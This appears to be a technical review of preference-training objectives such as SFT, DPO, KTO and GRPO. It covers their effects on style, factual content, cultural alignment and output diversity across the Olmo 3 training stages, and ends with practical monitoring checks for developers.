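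The objective made little difference to Llama's cooking answers because training on engineering answers hardly helped. The untrained model won 61.4% of comparisons, and the six source-only models won between 58.1% and 62.0%.

The training did change how Llama answered. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The untrained model replied that they flavor the gravy. After SFT and DPO on engineering answers, the model explained that they soak up fat, which would otherwise smoke or catch fire. The two replies give different reasons, so the content changed as well as the style. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge often rates such answers as helpful even though cooks might find them out of place.

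### What pseudo-labeling teaches

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generates three answers to each target prompt to make the pseudo-labels. Each answer becomes the chosen response in a pair, and the original human text becomes the rejected one. SFT uses only the AI answers.

SFT on this data gave Llama its best news score, 83.4%. DPO, KTO and ORPO all finished slightly lower, so using the rejected human summaries did not raise the judge's scores. PPO did much worse, at 61.4%. Its Reddit score is uncertain because the paper gives 71.87% in one place and 31.87% in another.

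These scores depend on how often the judge, GPT-5-nano, chooses the larger model's writing over human text. Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 pseudo-labeled pairs and found that the judge chose the AI answer over the human one in 96.5% of cases for news and 97.5% for cooking. The win rate also compares a trained model's output with human text, so a model that copied Llama-3.3-70B perfectly would score about 96.5% on news, whether or not its summaries were more accurate than the human ones.

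The Reddit scores also suggest that copying explains much of the gain, since learning what news readers want can't explain how well the pseudo-labeled SFT model did. It was trained only on news articles, yet it scored 95.7% on Reddit, higher than the DPO model trained on Reddit preferences.

Human raters might disagree with the judge here. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with people on only 60 questions from each of the two forums, and not on summaries. Agreement between the judge and individual annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

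A model can learn this way of writing from relatively little data. With a tenth of the pseudo-labels, news scores were 83.7% for SFT and 84.4% for KTO, slightly higher than with the full set. In 2024, Saeidi and colleagues evaluated DPO and its variants on a range of tasks and similarly found that training on small subsets of the data often gave close to the full performance.

### How varied the summaries were

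Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much 16 summaries of the same news article differed from one another. Each cell below shows lexical diversity (EAD) followed by semantic diversity (SBERT distance), both for Llama.

| Objective | Source only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Pseudo-labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.87, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.75, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.21 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.07 |
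| KTO | 0.76, 0.41 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.76, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.63, 0.21 | 0.76, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.68, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.25 |

The objective clearly mattered with source data only. DPO roughly halved semantic diversity relative to SFT, while KTO kept most of it. DPO also reduced diversity after mixed SFT, where it raised the win rate, but not after target SFT, where it didn't, so the loss of diversity seems to come with the preference learning itself. With source data only, KTO has a more attractive balance of score and diversity than DPO. It scored 21 points higher than SFT on Reddit and lost only 0.05 in semantic diversity, though it scored 7 points lower than DPO on news.

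Pseudo-labeling had a much larger effect than any objective. Semantic diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the four objectives that train on stored answers. GRPO kept a diversity of 0.25 and won 80.2% of comparisons on news, three percentage points less than SFT. This is probably the best result in the table for a developer who wants both diversity and a high win rate. PPO kept almost as much diversity, but its win rate was low, so some of that diversity may come from bad summaries.

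Karouzos and colleagues credit exploration during reinforcement learning for preserving variety. This explanation fits the pseudo-labeling column but not the first column, where PPO had the least variety of the six objectives on both measures.

Low variety isn't necessarily bad in a summary, because an article has a limited number of main points. Logical diversity fell to between 0.88 and 0.95 under pseudo-labeling, compared with 0.95 to 1.10 elsewhere, so the summaries of one article probably contradicted each other less. Sameness across articles is more worrying, and these measures don't capture it. A pseudo-labeled DPO model used the same template to summarize articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football: what the article discusses, what the author argues or describes, and what the article also recommends.

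### SFT, DPO and KTO on Arabic cultural norms

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these objectives on pairs whose responses differ in content. Its dataset, ArabPref, has 31,060 training pairs about behavior in 22 countries, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic. The chosen response describes what people in a country consider appropriate, and the rejected one describes what they discourage. The preferred answer therefore depends on the country. For example, advice on alcohol ranges from strict avoidance in Saudi Arabia to acceptance in most restaurants in Lebanon.

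Liang and colleagues combined ArabPref with the Arabic part of CARE, an existing set of cultural preferences. They trained two multilingual models and Jais, a model designed for Arabic, for three passes through the combined data with SFT, DPO and KTO. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy, which covers grammar and fluency. The table shows the average of the three ratings, first for English and then for Arabic.

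| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.40, 3.15 | 4.04, 3.26 | 3.91, 3.69 | 3.89, 3.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.69, 3.98 | 4.58, 3.57 | 4.18, 4.25 | 4.14, 4.47 |
| Jais-7B | 3.74, 3.54 | 4.62, 4.43 | 4.60, 4.34 | 3.86, 3.92 |

SFT had the highest English rating for all three models, but in Arabic a different objective was rated highest for each model. Liang and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, which fits the results in the table.

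SFT made Qwen's Arabic writing worse without hurting its content, the reverse of the usual worry about style training. Its literacy rating fell from 3.98 to 2.60, while its ratings for cultural appropriateness and general quality rose slightly. DPO left literacy almost unchanged at 3.94, and KTO raised it to 4.51. SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO and KTO did, which may partly explain the drop.

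A multiple-choice test measures more directly what the models know. It has 992 questions in each language, covering combinations of country and topic that were not in the training data. After training on the combined data, Qwen's English accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.6% with DPO and 67.1% with KTO. Its Arabic accuracy rose from 57.6% to 58.7% with DPO and 58.3% with KTO. Jais improved from 49.6% to 53.7% with DPO and 51.3% with KTO in English, and from 39.4% to 43.1% with DPO and 42.4% with KTO in Arabic. DPO scored higher than KTO each time, but a difference of one or two points is close to the sampling error for a test of this size.

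Liang and colleagues also report that SFT barely improved multiple-choice accuracy or even reduced it. The SFT models in that comparison were trained on PALM, a separate set of Arabic instructions, while the DPO and KTO models were trained on ArabPref, CARE or both. The 9.2 points Jais lost in English after SFT on PALM could therefore be due to the data rather than the objective.

### How KTO compares with DPO and SFT

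*SLIME* (2026) repeats the common claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO even without paired data. DPO did slightly better in the two sets of results here. In the news and cooking tests, DPO had the higher target score in 12 of 16 matched settings, and its average across all 16 was two points higher. On the Arabic ratings, it was ahead in 14 of 18 comparisons across the three choices of dataset. Results in both sets share models and data, so they are weaker evidence than the counts suggest.

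Whether KTO improves on SFT depends on the task. On news summaries, KTO beat the SFT model in five of eight settings, by up to 22 points. On cooking questions, it did worse than SFT in seven of eight. In the fact-learning test on QuALITY, KTO's best accuracy was no higher than the score before preference training.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger difference. The study used LLaMA-7B, an older model, and trained it on a mix of general and safety preferences. The table shows how often each trained model complied with harmful requests at a sampling temperature of 1.0. The first set of requests comes from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two sets are new.

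| Objective | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

DPO and KTO were close on the familiar requests but far apart on the new ones. The SFT model isn't a fair comparison because it had no safety data. The other four used the same preferences, so differences in data can't be the reason KTO complied with 34.3% of the DataAdvisor requests and DPO with 2.4%. Human annotators agreed with the judge on safety in 98.4% of cases, which makes these figures more trustworthy than most win rates.

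Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO maintained factual accuracy best on unfamiliar instructions. Both were often less concise than SFT. The two findings may be connected, since the judge's definition of factuality includes completeness and a longer answer can cover more. The judge matched human annotators on conciseness only 63.2% of the time.

None of this settles how good KTO is, partly because the same settings don't suit every objective. Karouzos and colleagues first give a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for DPO, KTO and ORPO, but later list $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO and $8\times10^{-7}$ for KTO, about a twelfth as much. If the later figures are right, KTO may have preserved more variety simply because it changed the model less. Their formula for KTO also omits the reference point $z_0$, but they trained with a standard library, so their runs probably included it.

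Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$ for DPO and KTO, but this doesn't make the amount of training equal. At the start, DPO multiplies the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients by $0.5\beta$. KTO gives each single answer a factor of $0.25\beta$, and averaging over the two halves of a split pair leaves

$$\tfrac12\times0.25\beta=0.125\beta$$

or a quarter of DPO's factor. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients and removes much of that difference. But splitting the pairs also doubles the number of examples, so KTO takes twice as many steps per pass at the same batch size. Jais, whose ratings KTO barely raised in English, might have done better with other settings.

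The split also puts KTO at a disadvantage in what it learns, because the worse of two good answers still counts as undesirable. Liang and colleagues split every pair this way. Karouzos and colleagues did the same with their pseudo-labels, which mark every human-written summary as undesirable.

KTO can score single answers, which might make it easier to add other goals to training. For example, a developer could add a reward for simpler language to the KTO loss. Reading-level formulas typically measure features such as word and sentence length, so the developer couldn't tell from a lower reading level whether the answers had kept the same information.

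KTO's main advantage is that it can use data that DPO can't, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users. A fairer test would train KTO on all of those ratings and DPO only on the prompts that received both a good and a bad answer, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

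## Loss of variety across the training stages of Olmo 3

In the news-summary experiments, training on one stronger model's answers reduced variety more than any choice of objective did. The usual explanation for mode collapse, however, is preference learning. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity and creativity as a side effect of methods such as RLHF. This is a loss of semantic variety, in which many fluent answers to one prompt have much the same content. It is far milder than the endless repetition of one token that Li and colleagues produced.

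Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence for this belief in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries of a single post were much less varied than SFT's in wording (EAD) and meaning (SBERT distance), though not in logical diversity. GPT-4 also judged PPO's summaries to be better than SFT's.

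Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike after PPO. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model's scoring alone doesn't explain it. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short answers better than long ones.

This comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured both steps and found that they affected the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the loss of variety from the pretrained model onwards.

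### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the pretrained base model, and the other 12 belong to three lineages trained from it.

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning followed.
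- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning followed.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a mixture.

The reinforcement learning in Think and Instruct used a version of GRPO with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

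Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, code and math to stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows the average change in SBERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
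|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety in Think. In Think, DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that remained after SFT, compared with more than a third in Instruct.

The figure of −38 for Instruct's SFT stage is relative to the base model, but that stage started from the Think-SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's variety, and training on the Instruct data raised this to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. The same loss function therefore reduced variety with one dataset and partly restored it with another, which is the study's best evidence that SFT has no fixed effect on variety.

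DPO's effect also depended on the task. In Instruct, it removed 63 points of the base model's variety on CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, but only 2 points on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. On grade-school math, it added 21 points, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because training changed them less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One code model that trained for longer changed more. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, yet its answers were as varied as the base model's. But its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

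### Does written reasoning narrow the answers?

The Think models reason before answering, which could itself lead them to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning trace, so that they had to answer immediately. The researchers report that this restored no variety and conclude that the collapse is in the models' weights.

Their results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the SBERT distance between Think's summaries of a Reddit post rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also roughly doubled for one of the two sets of news articles. But the summaries were much worse. For the Reddit posts, they won 13% of comparisons with human-written summaries, down from 38% with reasoning. Much of the recovered variety may therefore be differences among bad summaries.

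### More varied wording, fewer kinds of story

The creative-writing task shows why a measure of wording can miss mode collapse. The models wrote stories from prompts posted on Reddit.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Semantic diversity (SBERT distance) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of distinct stories (Vendi score) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
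| Logical diversity (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Win rate over the base model | – | 97% | 97% |

Lexical diversity more than tripled while semantic diversity fell by almost two thirds. Both can happen because EAD counts distinct word sequences across the whole set of 16 stories. If a model wrote 16 stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from a dead wife, each in fresh prose, the set would have a high EAD score and a low SBERT distance. A weaker model might write about a lighthouse, a bank robbery and a talking dog but repeat its own sentences within each story, which would give it a low EAD score and a high SBERT distance.

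The rise in EAD probably reflects both less repetition within stories and greater differences in wording between them. Sampling temperature also affects EAD, and the researchers used 0.6 for every model. At the base model's recommended setting of 1.0, its EAD on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23, still less than half of Think's score.

The Vendi score and the SBERT result use the same similarities between stories, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. The NLI score barely changed in Think, so its stories still contradicted one another about as often as before. Two stories with the same plot can contradict each other if the keeper is old in one and young in the other.

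### Variety among wrong answers and among right ones

Losing variety is good if the lost answers were wrong. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a math problem and eight different wrong ones. Training that corrects all eight mistakes will make its answers less varied, even if the model can still use every correct method it could use before.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They computed SBERT distance over all answers and over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. The last column below shows the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, and MBPP is a set of short Python exercises.

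| Task | Base (all, correct) | Think (all, correct) | Instruct (all, correct) | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers (Think, Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.333 | 0.196, 0.187 | 0.154, 0.155 | 95%, 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.135 | 0.051, 0.050 | 0.078, 0.074 | 70%, 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291, 0.196 | 0.089, 0.064 | 0.069, 0.058 | 65%, 62% |

On IFEval, nearly all of the loss came from reduced variety among correct responses. For example, an instruction to write a poem without the letter "e" has countless good answers, but the trained models produced a much narrower range of them. Removing errors accounted for a bit more than a third of the loss on MBPP and about nine tenths on HumanEval.

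The paper's text gives lower shares for real narrowing, 83% on IFEval and 38% on MBPP. The MBPP figure seems to be a mix-up, since 38% matches the share of Instruct's loss that came from removing errors. The average structural difference between two correct MBPP programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, which also points to real narrowing.

These shares are approximate because the models' correct answers come from different sets of problems. Only 19% of the base model's attempts at MBPP were correct, so the problems for which it had two correct answers were mostly easy. Think's correct answers cover more of the hard problems, which may allow more or fewer solutions than the easy ones.

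### Why the stages don't isolate the loss function

Every stage in Olmo 3 introduces new data along with a new objective, and the stages always come in the same order, so the stage table can't isolate the effect of DPO relative to SFT. Variety fell by 23 points during DPO in Instruct and by 4 in Think, but the two runs started from different checkpoints and used different preference pairs. Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged.

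Karouzos and colleagues think the starting checkpoint matters more than the preference pairs. They say that after SFT, both responses in a pair are already close to Think's usual answer, so DPO has little to change. But they didn't measure the gradients, and DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, however varied the model's outputs are. Training each lineage's SFT checkpoint on the other lineage's DPO data would show which factor matters more.

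They also advise developers who want variety to avoid SFT data from only one or two teachers. This advice is sensible and fits the news-summary experiments. But the two SFT datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also leave out the reasoning traces and include examples of calling software tools, so the study doesn't show that the wider range of sources alone caused the recovery.

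The role of the KL penalty is just as unclear. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning without one can partly undo the narrowing from DPO. Think gained 4 points during reinforcement learning, but Instruct lost 5 with the same method, and there was no run with a KL penalty for comparison.

To isolate the objective's effect, a study would need to train models with DPO and SFT on the same chosen responses, as Zhou and colleagues did, but measure the variety of their outputs.

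### SFT moves towards the variety of its data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used a different yardstick. They compared a model's variety with that of the people it should imitate, instead of with an earlier checkpoint. Their measure starts from the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

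Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, $q$ is the model and $p$ is the human population. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people picked at random agree half of the time. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time gives matching answers in 82% of pairs, so $R$ is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion (more variety than in the population).

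They fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group, and the model had to choose an answer as a member of that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. After SFT on the full data, the median ratios for all four were between 0.99 and 1.02 on every survey.

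A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, for example if it answers "agree" as often as people answer "disagree". So Skobelev and colleagues also measured total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution of answers match the human one. Its median fell from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 after, so the models learned most of the human distribution.

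The second test used human solutions to programming problems and compared program structure. Here the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of 1. SFT made the two over-dispersed models less varied and the two collapsed ones more varied.

Small datasets could make things worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 early on, before more data brought it back. Skobelev and colleagues show that the average ratio over many training runs is

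$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

where the variance is the variation in the model's probabilities between runs, and $b$ is the difference between the average trained model and the population. The first two terms can only raise the ratio. With few examples, each run commits too strongly to the answers it happened to see, which shows up as variance. The last term can be negative, and if it is large enough the model is over-dispersed.

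With enough data, the gap has to close, because

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

and the SFT loss, averaged over the population, is this KL divergence plus a constant. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of a match differ by at most 0.1. The bound is useful for a one-word survey answer. For a whole program, the divergence adds up over hundreds of tokens and can easily exceed 1, where the bound allows any gap at all. The programming result therefore rests on the experiment alone.

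These findings are consistent with the collapse of Think. SFT moves a model towards the variety of whoever wrote its data, and Think's data came from two related models rather than the public. Think-SFT may have copied its teachers' narrow range quite accurately. Measuring the variety of the teachers' own answers would test this, but the Olmo 3 study didn't include the teachers.

### Why reward training favors a few answers

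More data doesn't necessarily fix a gap that comes from the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a perfect optimizer of the usual RLHF objective would produce a narrow distribution. They derive this from the objective's exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the answers' rewards.

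When $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in reward makes the higher-reward answer nearly certain. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. RLHF and DPO usually use higher values, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), but these are still low enough to greatly overrepresent the majority's preference. In the example where a 55:45 preference became 88:12 at $\beta=0.1$, lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 would make the minority answer appear about once in 500 million samples.

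If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model. Suppose two methods correctly solve a problem, and the reference model uses the first nine times as often as the second. The optimum keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. This explains why a rare method would stay rare, but it does not explain why the method would become rarer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward less variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. For example, a model might keep one score per answer, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 for two correct answers and 0.5 for a wrong one. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its reward above average, which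 is $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ for the common correct answer and $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ for the rare one. The common answer's score therefore rises faster, although both answers are equally good. Dividing each reward by the answer's probability, as the paper proposes, removes this advantage.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, by contrast, that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the KL-regularized optimum does too, so it can't collapse onto a single answer. This helps little in practice, because an answer with a one in 22,000 chance will almost never appear among 16 samples.

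Experiments don't follow the theory closely. When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, their summaries became less varied as well as worse, although in theory a stronger penalty should keep a model nearer to the SFT model and so preserve more of its variety. The exact solution assumes a perfect optimizer, and real training doesn't reach it. The theory also has little to do with Olmo 3's biggest loss of variety, which happened during SFT, without any reward. It applies most directly to the DPO stage, because the reinforcement learning that followed had no KL term.

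If the target causes the loss of variety, one can change the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the example with two correct methods and $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of $0.1\times\ln 9\approx0.22$ for the rare method would make both equally likely. The paper reports more variety with no loss of quality. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead proposes maximizing variety subject to a minimum quality, and reports gains over RLHF in both variety and quality on a chat benchmark.

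### When a narrower model is better

For a single arithmetic question, a model that is right 93% of the time is better than one that is right 56% of the time. Losing variety matters more when a system samples many answers and chooses among them. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but voting also helped it less in a comparison at equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero math model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the first and 7 for the second, whose correct answers were half as varied.

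A model with less varied answers can fall behind a more varied one when both get many attempts. Think solved 88% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern as common in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where first attempts improve but the chance of at least one success in many attempts falls. Voting also reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods, it lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%.

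For stories, how much the loss of variety matters depends on how many people use the same prompt. A reader who wants one story is better off with Think, whose stories beat the base model's 97% of the time, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all use the same prompt will get many similar stories.

The loss is hardest to defend on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, SBERT distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 in both Think and Instruct. Instruct's answers also contradicted one another less than before, which suggests that it more often took the same side. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether that reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency. Their measures also don't show which views disappeared. Finding that out would require reading the answers.

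## What to monitor before, during and after training

Win rate can rise while accuracy, coverage or variety falls. A developer can look for such losses by auditing the training pairs beforehand, tracking several metrics during the run, and testing fresh samples at the end. Experiments support each check, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

### Before training: audit the pairs

The developer draws a few hundred response pairs at random and marks whether the responses in each pair differ in facts, in coverage, or only in style. The person or model marking the pairs needs a reliable source to check against, as the judge on QuALITY did. If 65% of 400 sampled pairs fall into one category, the margin of error for that estimate is about 5 percentage points.

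The chosen responses need the most careful check. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the chosen or rejected responses while holding the other fixed, and the quality of the chosen responses mattered far more. That result concerns quality in general, so it doesn't show that training against correct facts in the rejected responses is safe.

The developer should also record the mean length gap between chosen and rejected responses and how often the chosen one is longer, because a gap that is small on average can still appear in most pairs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of replies written at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest version was only 7.7 words longer than the coldest on average, but longer in 79.5% of cases.

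The third check is a small classifier that predicts which response won from style features alone, such as the differences in word count, bullets, bold type and exclamation marks. It is trained on some prompts and tested on others. If the order of the responses is random, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The same work on steering reports a probe by Namjoo and colleagues (2026) that used only length, negation and hedging. Without access to the questions, it separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the most predictable items lowered this to 0.528, close to chance.

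If several models wrote the responses, the developer should also test whether the identity of the model that wrote each response predicts the preference label. In *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preferences between descriptions of emotions, a probe given only the identity of the system that wrote each text scored 65.5, compared with 56.1 for length alone and 47.3 with the identities shuffled. Matching the texts for length barely reduced this effect.

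If style features alone predict the preference labels accurately, a model can lower its loss without learning much content. The labels aren't necessarily biased, since better answers may also be better organized. Sebastian Raschka recommends pairs that isolate the quality the developer wants to teach. Low accuracy from style features is only mildly reassuring, because the WebGPT reward model learned to strongly favor longer answers from pairs that favored them only slightly.

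### During training: follow several curves

The developer should log the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses separately, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. A margin of 20 nats might mean that the chosen response gained 5 and the rejected one lost 15, or that they lost 40 and 60. With KTO, the developer can log the same values for desirable and undesirable answers, and with SFT or GRPO, can compute them on a fixed set of pairs.

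| Curve | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen responses | Likelihood displacement | Whether the probability went to a paraphrase or a wrong answer |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | How strongly training suppresses them | Whether it suppresses their style or their facts |
| Margin | How well the model separates the pairs | Whether it uses style or content, and how well it writes |
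| KL divergence on fresh samples | How far the model has moved | Whether the change is good |
| Length of fresh samples | Padding or shrinking answers | Whether the added or missing words were useful |
| Share of samples with repeated phrases | Loops and collapse onto one token | Fluent errors and strings of unrelated words |
| End-of-text rate: the share of samples that stop before the length limit | Run-on answers | The quality of answers that do stop |

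The chosen log-probability is often the most useful training curve. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent. Performance improved when the chosen responses stayed more likely than under the reference model. When they became less likely, the agent lost earlier abilities despite larger margins. These runs used only 161 pairs, drawn from the same benchmark that measured the results, and a tool call usually has few correct alternatives, so in ordinary chat a fall in the chosen log-probability is a reason to read samples rather than proof of damage.

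To find out where the probability went, the developer can also track the probability of a paraphrase of each chosen response and that of a plausible wrong answer. If the paraphrase becomes more likely and the wrong answer doesn't, the displacement is probably harmless.

The developer can also measure how unlikely the fresh samples are under the starting model. Li and colleagues found that this detects the strings of unrelated words that repetition counts miss. In their two SimPO runs from a fine-tuned Llama-3, the average negative log-probability per token under the starting model was 1.35 for samples from the shorter run and 3.86 for samples from the longer run, which produced worse text. Some rise is normal when the style changes, so the developer should check the number against the samples. A developer with access to the model's hidden states can also watch for the shared offset that precedes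 collapse onto one token.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Held-out loss is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss was lowest near step 600 in three runs. Task accuracy also peaked there in one run, but in the other two it peaked at the end of training, at step 1,396. Relying on held-out ranking accuracy can instead lead to training for too long, as when longer SimPO training improved ranking accuracy but made the writing worse.

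A better method is to save checkpoints regularly and sample answers from each on a set of development prompts. The developer sets minimum levels of accuracy and coverage in advance and discards every checkpoint that falls below them. Among the remaining checkpoints that reach the target style, the one with the lowest KL divergence is a sensible choice because it has changed least.

The final test should use questions that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. If ten equally good checkpoints were scored independently, each with a standard error of one percentage point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

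### After training: test fresh samples

The samples must come from the trained model, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that a fixed set of answers can't show whether correcting one bias has introduced another. They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family.

Each test needs to compare the trained model with both the starting model and a control trained on the same data without the style change, like the no-tone models in the warmth experiments. The difference from the starting model is the total change, and the control shows how much of it would have happened anyway. If a model rewrote the training replies, the same model should rewrite the control's replies without changing their tone. For preference pairs, it can make the control by rewriting the chosen responses in the style of the rejected ones.

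- **Target style:** how often the attribute appears, including on prompts where it would be out of place, such as "Great question!" after a bereavement.
- **Factual accuracy:** open-ended questions with known answers, some of which include a mistaken belief.
- **Coverage:** the share of facts present from a checklist written before training, since claim precision alone can rise when answers leave things out.
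- **Confidence:** the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with refusals counted separately.
- **Variety:** differences in meaning among repeated answers to one prompt, measured among correct answers where possible.

A model judge's overall preference can't replace these tests. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

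Before interpreting a difference, the developer should compare two sets of samples from the unchanged starting model. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The measured difference between the two sets should be zero within the margin of error. Most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from the tested models rather than the judge, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would have.

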